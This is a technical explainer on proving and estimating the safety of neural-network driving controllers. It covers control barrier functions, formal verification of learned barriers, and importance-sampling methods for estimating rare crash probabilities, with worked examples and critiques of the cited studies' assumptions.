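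The first test used a network with 50 hidden neurons that had learned to trace a spiral and had to avoid two small circles along the way. The unconstrained network cut into a circle, with h reaching −0.031. All eight constrained versions stayed outside the circles, whichever layer the software adjusted and whether it changed six weights or 100. Adjusting six last-layer weights roughly doubled the computing time, while adjusting 100 hidden-layer weights multiplied it by 19.

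### From the car's position to the network's output

A driving network outputs a command, but collision avoidance concerns the car's position, so Xiao and colleagues use a model of the vehicle to connect the two. They start with a barrier b for the car and differentiate it using the car's equations of motion until the command appears. The resulting condition on the command becomes the network's output specification, h ≥ 0.

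For the braking car, b = d − 5 − v²/12, and with γ = 1 the condition on the command u is −v − vu/6 + b ≥ 0. A neural ODE outputs the command's rate of change, u̇, so bounding it requires differentiating once more and applying a second barrier condition, again with γ = 1. If the car is 50 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s and already braking at 3 m/s², the second condition becomes u̇ ≤ −2.05, so the braking must increase by at least 2.05 m/s² per second.

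Suppose also that the trained network would increase it by only 0.5, and that the network's output is a weighted sum of two neurons with current values of 1 and 2. The quadratic program then makes the smallest weight change that brings the output to −2.05, lowering the first weight by 0.31 and the second by 0.62.

### The lidar driving test

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. The ego car starts behind another vehicle at 18 m/s, and the other vehicle drives at a constant 13.5 m/s. The lidar returns 100 distances from all round the car, with a range of 20 m. The network learned from 200 example drives, each with 100 steps of 0.1 s, which a controller with its own barrier function had generated. The safety requirement is

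b = (x − x_p)² + (y − y_p − y_d)² − R² ≥ 0,

where (x, y) and (x_p, y_p) are the positions of the ego car and the other vehicle. The formula describes a disc of radius R that covers the other vehicle, with its centre shifted sideways by y_d, and the ego car must stay outside the disc.

Xiao and colleagues then added noise to the lidar data and compared four controllers in 100 cases: the plain neural ODE, a safety filter with fixed barrier settings, BarrierNet, and a controller that used invariance propagation to adjust the lidar input. BarrierNet, which several of the same researchers had developed, is also a safety filter, but its barrier settings are trained, so it can learn to intervene less. Xiao and colleagues consider it harder to train than their invariance propagation method because the training must also find reference commands and the relative weights among them.

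| Controller | Path error | Conservativeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 0.46 | −13.1 ± 1.49 | −17.26 |
| Safety filter | 0.96 | 27.69 ± 1.08 | 24.60 |
| BarrierNet | 0.34 | 8.51 ± 0.33 | 7.69 |
| Invariance propagation | 0.36 | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 1.83 |

Path error is the mean squared difference from the reference path. Safety and conservativeness should both be at least zero, and conservativeness should be as small as possible. Xiao and colleagues do not define either of these two measures, but the figures fit one interpretation well. Under it, conservativeness is the average, over the 100 runs, of the smallest value of b in each run, and safety is the lowest of those 100 values. In all four rows, safety is 2.3 to 2.9 spreads below conservativeness, which is about where one would expect the lowest of 100 values.

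If that interpretation is right, the plain network drove into the disc in practically every run, and the other three controllers never did. The values are squared distances, and converting them to metres requires R, which Xiao and colleagues do not state. If R were 5 m, the closest approach to the disc would be about 2.0 m with the filter, 0.7 m with BarrierNet and 0.2 m with invariance propagation.

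The result supports the claim that all three constrained controllers prevent collisions under lidar noise. It is weaker evidence that invariance propagation drives better than BarrierNet. Invariance propagation passed closer to the other vehicle, but BarrierNet's path was at least as close to the reference. Passing closer also helps only if the car knows the other vehicle's position accurately. In the 5 m example, a position error of 20 cm would use up the whole margin.

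### What the guarantee assumes

The network in this test received the positions and speeds of both vehicles as well as the lidar data. Xiao and colleagues say in an appendix that the positions and speeds come from "other sensors (e.g. GPS or communication)". The noise therefore affected only the lidar data, while the safety constraint used exact positions. The quadratic program could correct for the bad lidar reading because it had the obstacle's exact position. The test shows that a bad lidar reading need not cause a collision when the car has a good second source of information, but not that the car can find the obstacle with a noisy lidar. Proving that would require a bound on the perception error.

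A second assumption is that the vehicle model is accurate. Xiao and colleagues list unknown dynamics among the limitations of earlier barrier methods that their work removes. That is true for the spiral, where the neural ODE is itself the system of interest and its equations are fully available, but not for the car. The condition on the command comes from differentiating b along the car's equations of motion, so if a real car brakes at 2 m/s² when the software commands 3, the condition holds for the model but not for the car. Their method does remove the requirement that the command enter the vehicle model linearly.

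The proof also needs the quadratic program to have a solution. Xiao and colleagues argue that it always has one because the adjusted parameters are "usually unconstrained". If the weights can take any value, the network can output any command. But brakes can't carry out every command. In the earlier example of a vehicle stopping 35 m ahead, the barrier requires braking at 7 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. A filter that includes the brake limit finds no solution, so the software can at least detect that the guarantee has lapsed. A program that adjusts unconstrained weights still finds a solution, commanding 7 m/s² with no indication that anything is wrong. Designers could add the brake limit as another specification, but the argument that a solution always exists would then fail.

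The theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at every instant, but the software solves the quadratic program once per time step and uses that solution until the next step. The proof therefore does not cover safety between steps. Xiao and colleagues report that their paths stayed safe between steps in the spiral task, where a competing shielding method protected only the sampled points, but this is an experimental result for short steps.

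They acknowledge three other limits. The activation functions must be smooth, which rules out ReLU, the most common type. Someone must supply the specification in advance. The method also works less well in deeper networks, because the gradients that carry the condition back to early layers shrink towards zero.

### Learning the barrier itself

For the braking car, a formula for stopping distance was enough to construct h. With steering, several vehicles and an irregular road, a suitable formula is much harder to find, so researchers often train a network to be the barrier. They sample states, measure how badly the network violates the barrier condition at each one, and adjust the weights to reduce the total violation (the training loss).

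A loss of zero means only that the condition holds at the samples. Forward invariance requires it at every point of the boundary, and a single violation, which sampling can easily miss, is enough for the car to leave the set. Suppose a developer trains a barrier for the braking car on 10,000 random states with gaps from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. If the barrier is wrong in a patch 0.5 m wide and 0.1 m/s high, the chance that no sample falls in the patch is about 85%. In that case, the loss could be zero even though a car passing through the patch leaves the safe set. A small positive loss doesn't rule out this failure either, because it may be an average of many points that satisfy the condition and one that seriously violates it. A learned barrier therefore needs a separate proof that the condition holds at every point of the boundary.

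### Exact checks of ReLU barriers

The most conclusive proofs are available for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each one. It has no derivative at the kinks where regions meet, so the smooth version of Nagumo's condition does not apply there. Some earlier verifiers assumed a derivative there anyway. A 2023 method avoided that assumption but had to examine every combination of regions that meet on the boundary. If n regions share a point, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

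Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, a 2026 conference paper, prove that checking the regions one at a time is enough. Let the car and its controller together follow ẋ = f(x), and let h have the constant slope wᵢ in region i. The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when

wᵢ·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point in region i,

for every region that the boundary crosses or shares a whole face with. In each such region, the motion along the boundary must never point outwards.

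To find these regions, the algorithm takes one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them to locate the boundary. It then follows the boundary from region to region through their shared faces, which finds every region if the boundary is in one piece. In each region, an optimiser looks for a boundary point where wᵢ·f(x) is negative. If it finds one, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the solver dReal tries to prove that no such point exists. dReal works to a numerical tolerance, so its result is sometimes inconclusive. The algorithm also checks that the set contains every intended starting state and no unsafe states.

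Because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, the method can disprove a candidate barrier as well as prove one. Ren and colleagues tested it on 24 candidate barriers for four systems with two to six state variables, proving 17 and disproving seven. The 2023 method proved five of the 24 and either gave no answer or ran out of memory on the rest. The exact method requires the equations f(x) to be fully known, and the four systems are mathematical test cases rather than vehicles.

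### Bounds for smooth barriers

Barriers with smooth activation functions have no linear regions to list, so verifiers compute bounds instead. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lays a grid over the state space and keeps the cells where the barrier function h has different signs at different corners. For each cell, it bounds the system's motion and the gradient of h, then multiplies the two to get the worst possible rate of change of h. The cell passes if some permitted control keeps this worst-case rate safe. Otherwise, the program splits the cell and tries again, up to a limit.

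Selecting cells by their corners can miss a cell that the boundary crosses, because the boundary can enter and leave through the same side without changing the sign of h at any corner. Zhang and colleagues assume that h is close to monotonic within a small cell, which would prevent this, but they do not verify the assumption.

Zhang and colleagues contribute a tighter bound on the gradient. CROWN, a general-purpose verifier, encloses each activation function between straight lines and derives limits on its slope from them. For tanh, the slope is exactly 1 − tanh², which is largest at zero and falls off on both sides, so its maximum and minimum over any interval are easy to calculate. Their version of CROWN, called LightCROWN, uses these exact values. The table gives the percentage of boundary cells that each program certified with no extra safety margin. Adversarial training means training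 the barrier on the perturbed states where it performs worst.

| System (state variables) | CROWN, ordinary training | LightCROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, adversarial training | LightCROWN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 91.1 | 91.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Dubins car (3) | 83.4 | 86.0 | 75.6 | 90.5 |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 48.8 | 71.2 | 37.5 | 92.8 |

The tighter bounds help, especially for the quadrotor, but none of these figures proves safety, because invariance requires every cell to pass. The abstract gives success rates of up to 100%, whereas the highest in this comparison is 99.3%. The program reports a failed cell as "unsafe" whether it contains a real violation or the bounds there are too loose.

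When Zhang and colleagues required a small margin (α = 0.1), LightCROWN's rate for the quadrotor fell from 71.2% to 13.2% with ordinary training, but only from 92.8% to 87.3% with adversarial training. As with the controllers in the ARCH competition, training affects how much of a network developers can verify.

The Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle with a position and a heading, is the closest of the three to driving. In the equations Zhang and colleagues print, the control inputs add directly to the car's velocity along both axes, so the controller can push the car sideways. Even a complete proof for that model would not apply to a car that can only move in the direction its wheels point.

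### Guarantees from sampled transitions

Both of these verifiers need the equations of motion. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses data instead. Each sample records a state x, the input u that the controller applied, and the state x⁺ one time step later. Besides these samples, the only information the method needs about the system is a Lipschitz constant L, which means that if two pairs (x, u) are a distance c apart, the next states are at most Lc apart.

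The sampled states serve as the corners of a mesh of triangles, or of their higher-dimensional equivalents, and h is linear on each triangle. This gives the same kind of function as a ReLU network, but here an optimiser chooses the value of h at each corner directly, so the safety conditions can be hard constraints instead of terms in a loss. With h ≥ 0 as the safe side, the main condition is that for every corner x of triangle i, at least one sampled input leads to a next state with

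h(x⁺) > γᵢh(x) + bLcᵢ.

Here γᵢ ≥ 0 may differ between triangles, b is the steepest slope allowed for h, and cᵢ is the size of the triangle, measured in both state and input. The last term accounts for the unsampled points. Any state in the triangle lies within cᵢ of a corner, so its next state lies within Lcᵢ of that corner's next state, and h can differ between the two by at most bLcᵢ. If the corners satisfy the condition by at least that margin, every point in the triangle satisfies it too. The guarantee is therefore deterministic, even though it rests on finitely many samples.

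The optimiser finds the barrier and the safe set together, so nobody has to guess the set first. Strong and colleagues also describe how to request more samples in places where the extra data would enlarge the set. They say their method works with sparser data than earlier approaches that cover the whole space evenly.

If L is too small, the proof is invalid, while an L that is too large only makes the safe set smaller. Strong and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because there are many methods for estimating L from data. But an estimate from samples can miss a sudden change between them, such as a patch of ice where the same brake command has much less effect. For a car, a limit derived from physics would be more convincing than one fitted to test drives.

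### How the cost grows with dimension

Strong and colleagues demonstrate their method on two-dimensional systems, and a rough calculation for the braking car suggests why larger systems are difficult. Suppose each transition lasts 0.1 s and the barrier assumes braking at 4 m/s², while the brakes can deliver 6 m/s². At 20 m/s on the edge of the safe set, full braking raises h by about 1 m per step. The slope of this barrier is at most 5.1 for speeds up to 20 m/s, and L is about 1.05, so the term bLcᵢ stays below 1 m only if the triangles are smaller than about 0.19, in metres and metres per second. Covering gaps up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s takes more than 100,000 sampled states at that size. Slower cars gain less per step and would need even closer samples. Adding two more variables with 150 values each, such as the speed and acceleration of a car ahead, would raise the number to more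 than two billion.

Grids grow in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used 600 cells per dimension for the pendulum (360,000 in total), 50 for the Dubins car (125,000) and six for the quadrotor (46,656). Keeping 600 per dimension for the quadrotor would have required about 5 × 10¹⁶ cells. The coarser grid makes the bounds looser. Splitting cells can tighten them, but halving a cell in every dimension produces 64 pieces for the quadrotor, compared with four for the pendulum.

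The exact method avoids a grid, but the boundary crosses more regions as the numbers of state variables and neurons rise. The table gives running times from Ren and colleagues for barriers of the same size on different systems. A dash means they did not test that combination.

| Neurons in hidden layers | 2 state variables | 3 state variables | 4 state variables | 6 state variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
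| 32 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 88.1 | – |
| 96 | 94.8 | 469.5 | – | – |
| 8 + 8 | – | – | 7.8 | 347.7 |
| 12 + 12 | – | – | 55.1 | 31,112.6 |

The times have no stated unit, but if they are in seconds, the longest is 8.6 hours, for a network with 24 neurons. The systems differ in linearity as well as dimension (only the one with four variables is linear), so the table shows the trend but doesn't isolate its cause. The overtaking test by Xiao and colleagues uses four variables per vehicle, or eight in all before any simplification, which is more than any system in these verification experiments.

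### Networks that are safe by construction

Another way to avoid verifying a barrier condition is to design a network whose path stays inside a set whatever its weights are. Training can then improve the driving without weakening the guarantee. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (Liu, Wang and Manchester, 2026) does this for a robot that must travel between any two points in a safe region.

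Their network learns an invertible map g that smoothly deforms the safe region into a ball of radius 1. Inside the ball, planning is trivial. The robot moves in a straight line towards the goal,

ż = λ(z* − z),

where z = g(x) is the robot's position in the ball, z* is the goal and λ sets the speed. A straight line between two points of a ball never leaves it, so when the inverse of g carries the line back to the original region, the resulting curved path never leaves that region either. The corresponding barrier is h(x) = 1 − |g(x)|², and Liu and colleagues show that it satisfies ḣ ≥ −2λh throughout the region. The guarantee also holds for a moving goal, provided the goal stays in the region. The design limits how much g can stretch or compress distances, which gives a known upper limit on the robot's speed.

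The map was trained on 2,500 safe and 2,500 unsafe points in a two-dimensional corridor with obstacles. The data covered a single goal, but in the examples the robot also reached a goal elsewhere without retraining.

The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the region that g maps to the ball. It does not guarantee that this region excludes every obstacle, because the network's information about obstacles comes only from sampled points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the safety requirement depends on how accurately the samples represent the true sets. With learned barriers, the sampling problem concerns the robot's motion. Here it concerns whether the region is free of obstacles, which is easier to handle because someone can compare a fixed region with a floor plan before the robot moves.

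Two further restrictions matter for driving. The controller sets the robot's velocity directly, which a car's controller cannot do. The region also can't have holes, such as another vehicle in the middle of the road, because no smooth invertible map turns a region with a hole into a solid ball. Liu and colleagues leave regions with holes to future work and expect that the robot would then reach its goal from almost all starting points rather than all.

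## The case for sampling: estimating how often the car fails

The proofs described so far need either equations for the car or a limit on how sharply its motion can change, and most get much harder with each added state variable. Sampling needs neither the equations nor the limit. A tester draws traffic situations from the distribution P₀, runs the whole car through them in simulation and counts the failures to estimate the failure probability. The precision of the estimate depends only on that probability and the number of runs. A camera network with a billion weights therefore needs no more runs than a one-line braking rule that fails equally often, although each run takes longer.

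The test treats the car as a black box, so it covers the sensors, the networks and the connections between them. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that flaws in complex systems often arise where components meet, so testing each component separately is not enough. They add that manufacturers increasingly buy hardware and software whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

Sampling also estimates how often the car crashes, which is what the public asks. A verifier's counterexample doesn't show whether a failure happens every week or once in a million years. Since no car can avoid every crash, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, treat how often failures happen as more important than whether they can happen. They compared two neural networks that drive a simulated racing car from images. The average scores were almost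 the same, 903 and 899, but one network scored extremely low in about 25 runs per million and the other in about 9.5.

### What plain sampling costs

Suppose a car completes n independent runs without a failure. If its probability of failure per run is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls below 5% once np exceeds 3. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n. The first network that Prebet and colleagues tested had no crashes in 1,000 runs of default traffic, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on its crash rate in such runs. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a crash.

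Estimating p takes more runs than bounding it. The estimate is the number of failures divided by n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np), so a relative error of ε requires

n ≈ 1/(pε²).

For ε = 10%, the tester has to see about 100 failures, which takes 10⁸ runs if p is 10⁻⁶. About a third of the estimates would still be off by more than 10%, and getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many runs. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a figure of 10¹¹ runs for a probability of 10⁻⁹ in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. Sinha and colleagues' racing simulations took up to a minute each. At a minute per run, 10⁸ runs would take one processor 190 years.

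The same calculation applies to road testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. By the 3/n rule, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a press account of the report, gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had by then logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

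Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo of the distance required, which range from 5 to 30 billion miles depending on the size of the improvement. It criticises all three for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

The mileage argument considers only the car's driving record. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much the miles add to earlier evidence. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, which a single software update could make false.

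### Importance sampling

Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but plain sampling needs just as many of them to estimate how often the car fails. Importance sampling reduces the number of miles needed by making dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road, then correcting the estimate for that change.

In the running example, suppose that the car brakes as hard as it can as soon as the obstacle comes into view. In one run in 1,000, the road is slippery and limits braking to 4.5 m/s². Independently, in one run in 1,000, a bend hides the obstacle until the gap is 40 m. The car stops in time if only one of these happens. On the slippery road it stops in 44.4 m, which is 5.6 m short of the obstacle, and after a late sighting it stops in 33.3 m, which is 6.7 m short. It crashes only if both happen together, because it then needs 44.4 m to stop and has only 40 m, so the probability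 of a crash is one in a million.

Now let the tester give each problem a probability of one half. A quarter of the runs end in a crash, but each crash counts only by its weight,

w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x),

where p₀(x) is the probability of the situation on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. Here the weight is (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 250 crashes, and the estimate is 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 5.5%. Plain sampling would need some 330 million runs for the same precision.

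The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every situation that can cause a failure some chance of appearing in the test. The best possible q draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the answer. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate it.

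### The cross-entropy method

In the example, the tester knew which problems to make more common. The cross-entropy method learns this from the runs themselves. The tester first chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and starts with the one that describes ordinary traffic. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of situations from the current distribution and simulate them.
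2. Rank the runs by the safety measure and keep the worst ones, for example the worst tenth.
3. Weight the kept runs by p₀/q, so that situations that are more plausible on the road count for more.
4. Move to the member of the family that fits the weighted runs best.

"Best" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the new mean is the weighted average of the kept runs. The tester repeats the rounds until the worst tenth of runs are all real failures, then draws a final batch and computes the importance-sampling estimate.

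Suppose the gap at which the car notices the obstacle is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. On a dry road, the car violates its 5 m requirement if it notices the obstacle at less than 38.3 m, which happens about seven times in a million. The table shows the values that large batches would produce.

| Round | Mean gap in the test (m) | Runs kept: gap below (m) | New mean (m) |
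|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 44.8 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 43.4 | 38.3 | 37.3 |

The first round almost certainly produces no failures, but its worst runs still show the direction in which failures lie. After three rounds, more than half of the runs fail. With 1,000 runs per round and 1,000 more for the final estimate, the relative error is about 7%. Plain sampling would need roughly 28 million runs to match that.

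Gains of this size are realistic when few quantities vary. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) studied a car cutting in, which they described using only its speed and the distance it leaves. Their sampler, which searches over driving styles such as "fast and close", was about 10,000 times faster than plain sampling and 33% faster than the cross-entropy method.

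### An end-to-end network on a simulated highway

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a much larger problem. They rebuilt about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California in a simulator that produces camera images and lidar readings. The ego car shared the road with five other vehicles. One version of the ego car drove mainly by lidar, and the other used an end-to-end highway network that turned images and lidar readings into driving commands.

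To obtain P₀, they trained several networks to imitate the drivers in recordings of traffic on the same road, and treated the differences between the networks as differences between drivers. A situation X therefore included 404 network weights that set the other drivers' habits, as well as each vehicle's starting position, direction and speed. The learned sampler boxed the ego car in and gave the vehicles behind it 20% higher starting speeds.

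It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The gain was modest partly because the weight p₀/q multiplies together one factor for each quantity that varies. If each of 400 factors is 1.1, the product is about 4 × 10¹⁶, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore limited the sampler's shift in the average of each network weight to 0.01, which also kept the other drivers' behavior reasonably humanlike.

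The table gives their estimates, with standard errors, of dangerous events per million runs for the camera-based version. An event counts as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the ego car, falls to the threshold or below.

| Threshold (s) | Cross-entropy, 50,000 runs | Plain sampling, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 |
| 0.23 | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 |
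| 0.24 | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 |
| 0.25 | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 |

The cross-entropy method gives smaller standard errors at the three stricter thresholds, but the run counts exclude the 20,000 runs used to learn the sampler. For the lidar version, learning took 500,000 runs, five times as many as the final estimate used. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have been more precise at the strictest threshold.

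The cross-entropy estimates are also lower in every row, although the four rows come from the same runs and so aren't independent evidence. At 0.24 s the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. For the lidar version, O'Kelly and colleagues had 1.3 million plain runs as a baseline, and the cross-entropy estimate was below it at three of four thresholds, by 19% in one case. A sampler that undersampled some kinds of failure would produce this pattern.

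### Neural bridge sampling and later methods

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break it into a series of less rare ones. A probability of 10⁻⁶ is the product of six factors of 1/10. For the braking car, the first factor could be the chance that the final gap is below 20 m, the second the chance that it is below 15 m given that it is below 20 m, and so on. Estimating one factor to within about 4% takes 5,400 runs, so all six take 32,400 runs instead of 10⁸, with a combined error of 10%. The hard part is generating situations that already satisfy one condition in order to test the next.

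Multilevel splitting, an established method, uses hard cut-offs like these. Neural bridge sampling, from Sinha and colleagues, instead uses a series of distributions in which safer situations become gradually less likely. At each stage, the program adjusts the situations to make the run more dangerous while keeping them plausible under P₀. This requires the gradient of the safety measure, or an approximation to it. A normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, then reshapes each distribution to look like a standard normal one. This makes neighbouring distributions overlap more, which reduces the error in estimating the ratio between them.

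In theory, the advantage over plain sampling grows almost in proportion to 1/p. Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated every test ten times. The table shows the typical relative error (the square root of their reported mean squared error).

| Test | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
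|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional formula | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing network A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing network B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling did best in every test, but its error on the racing networks was 35 to 48%, so those estimates are accurate enough only for a rough ranking. The racing errors also measure only how much the estimates varied between repeats, because even two million plain runs did not give a true value accurate enough to compare them with. They would not reflect a consistent underestimate.

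Other researchers had formally verified the neural controller for the car on the hill, covering a range of starting positions and a starting speed of zero. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, the controller missed its target in about 16 runs per million. The proof was correct but did not cover moving starts. Sampling could measure how often the controller failed outside the verified range.

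Later methods improve both the search and the error estimates. Corso, Kim and colleagues trained a sampler that chooses each disturbance based on the current state of the simulation, instead of fixing all of them at the start, and tested it on an inverted pendulum. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) moves the search into the simpler latent space of a normalizing flow and tests this on three simulators of autonomous systems. In numerical examples, the method in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) estimated probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, and its advantage over two older methods grew as the events became rarer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of samples, whereas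 ordinary standard errors are reliable only when the number of samples is large.

Researchers have also begun testing complete driving systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two learned samplers found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain sampling found none. The paper focuses more on finding and diagnosing failures than on estimating how often they occur.

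In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They ran it in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, and used importance sampling to make other drivers' dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. They estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The tests also showed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed.

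Supporters of sampling promise this kind of answer, which compares a complete driving system with people in a unit anyone can understand. However, it is a weak test of importance sampling, because at three crashes per 1,000 miles, plain sampling would reach 10% accuracy in about 33,000 simulated miles. The faster method needs to be tested on a car as safe as a human driver, for which plain sampling would need about 33 million miles.

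The result also depends on the simulated traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that the method adjusts the probabilities of human errors to fit crash statistics. This is partly why simulated human drivers crashed at almost exactly the real rate.

### Failure modes that the sampler misses

The main technical objection to importance sampling is that it can produce an estimate that is far too low, with a small error margin. Suppose the braking car also crashes whenever low sun blinds its camera, which happens in one run in 100,000. The true crash probability is then 11 in a million. The tester doesn't know about the sun and makes only slippery roads and late sightings more common. In 99% of such tests, none of the 1,000 runs includes low sun, and the tester reports about one crash in a million, give or take 5.5%.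 About one test in 400 includes a blinded car on a dry road with a clear view. That run has a weight of about 4, which raises the estimate to about 4,000 in a million. These rare high estimates make the average over many tests correct, although almost every individual estimate is wrong.

Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, and the usual diagnostic, the standard error, is misleading because it is calculated from the same runs. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its example, failures occur in both tails of a normal distribution, but the sampler concentrates on one. The true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error the tester calculates very likely stays moderate.

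They also demonstrated the problem on a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, yet it reported a relative error below 5% in most cases. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions worked well, but choosing two requires knowing the number of regions.

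The same thing happens with learned samplers in driving. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learned to produce sensor errors that cause collisions at a junction. Collisions with cars from the north were so much more frequent that they dominated the training data, and the model missed collisions with cars from other directions. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction, which was possible because they already knew what was missing. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared such a model with the cross-entropy method. In one scenario, the diffusion model scored 0.43 for coverage of the true range of failures, against 0.24 for the cross-entropy method, but its coverage was still far from complete.

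One remedy is to train several samplers and combine their results, as Corso, Kim and colleagues do. They also describe defensive importance sampling, which draws part of the test from ordinary traffic. If a tenth of the runs are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the worst-case variance. However, these runs are unlikely to find the missing failures. In the example, 100 ordinary runs would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including low sun.

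*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the samplers apart, so they do not all settle on the same failure region, and keeps a broad extra distribution to explore the rest. The method can start without any known failures. These changes make it less likely to miss a failure region, but the tester still cannot tell from them whether it has missed one.

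### Certifying an upper bound

Arief, Huang and colleagues propose Deep-PrAE, a method that aims for an upper bound on how often the car fails rather than an accurate estimate. A regulator needs such a bound to decide whether a car is safe enough. The bound may count some safe situations as failures but must not leave out any real ones.

The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a situation causes a failure, so does every situation that is at least as extreme in every respect. If the braking car stops safely when it can brake at 5 m/s² and sees the obstacle at 46 m, for example, it must also stop safely with better grip, a longer view, or both. Each safe run therefore rules out failure in a rectangle of milder situations, and all failures must lie outside these rectangles. The probability of a situation falling outside them is an upper bound on p.

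The uncleared region has a jagged edge, which makes importance sampling inefficient. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate safe situations from failures, then makes the network stricter until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles. An optimiser then finds the region's dominating points, the most likely situations in each part of it. The final sampler is a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point, so it covers every part of the region. If the network classifies poorly, the bound becomes looser but remains valid.

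Arief, Huang and colleagues tested the method on an automated car following a human driver for 60 s, with the lead driver choosing a random action every 4 s. The rectangles alone produced 5,644 dominating points, and the neural network reduced them to 42. They report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method with one normal distribution both gave lower estimates than two less restricted samplers, which suggests that the first two missed failures. Plain sampling never produced a crash, so there was no true value to compare the estimates with.

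The certificate requires the tester to know the distribution of the random inputs. The original proof also requires this distribution to be normal, but *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to other distributions in which extreme values are sufficiently rare.

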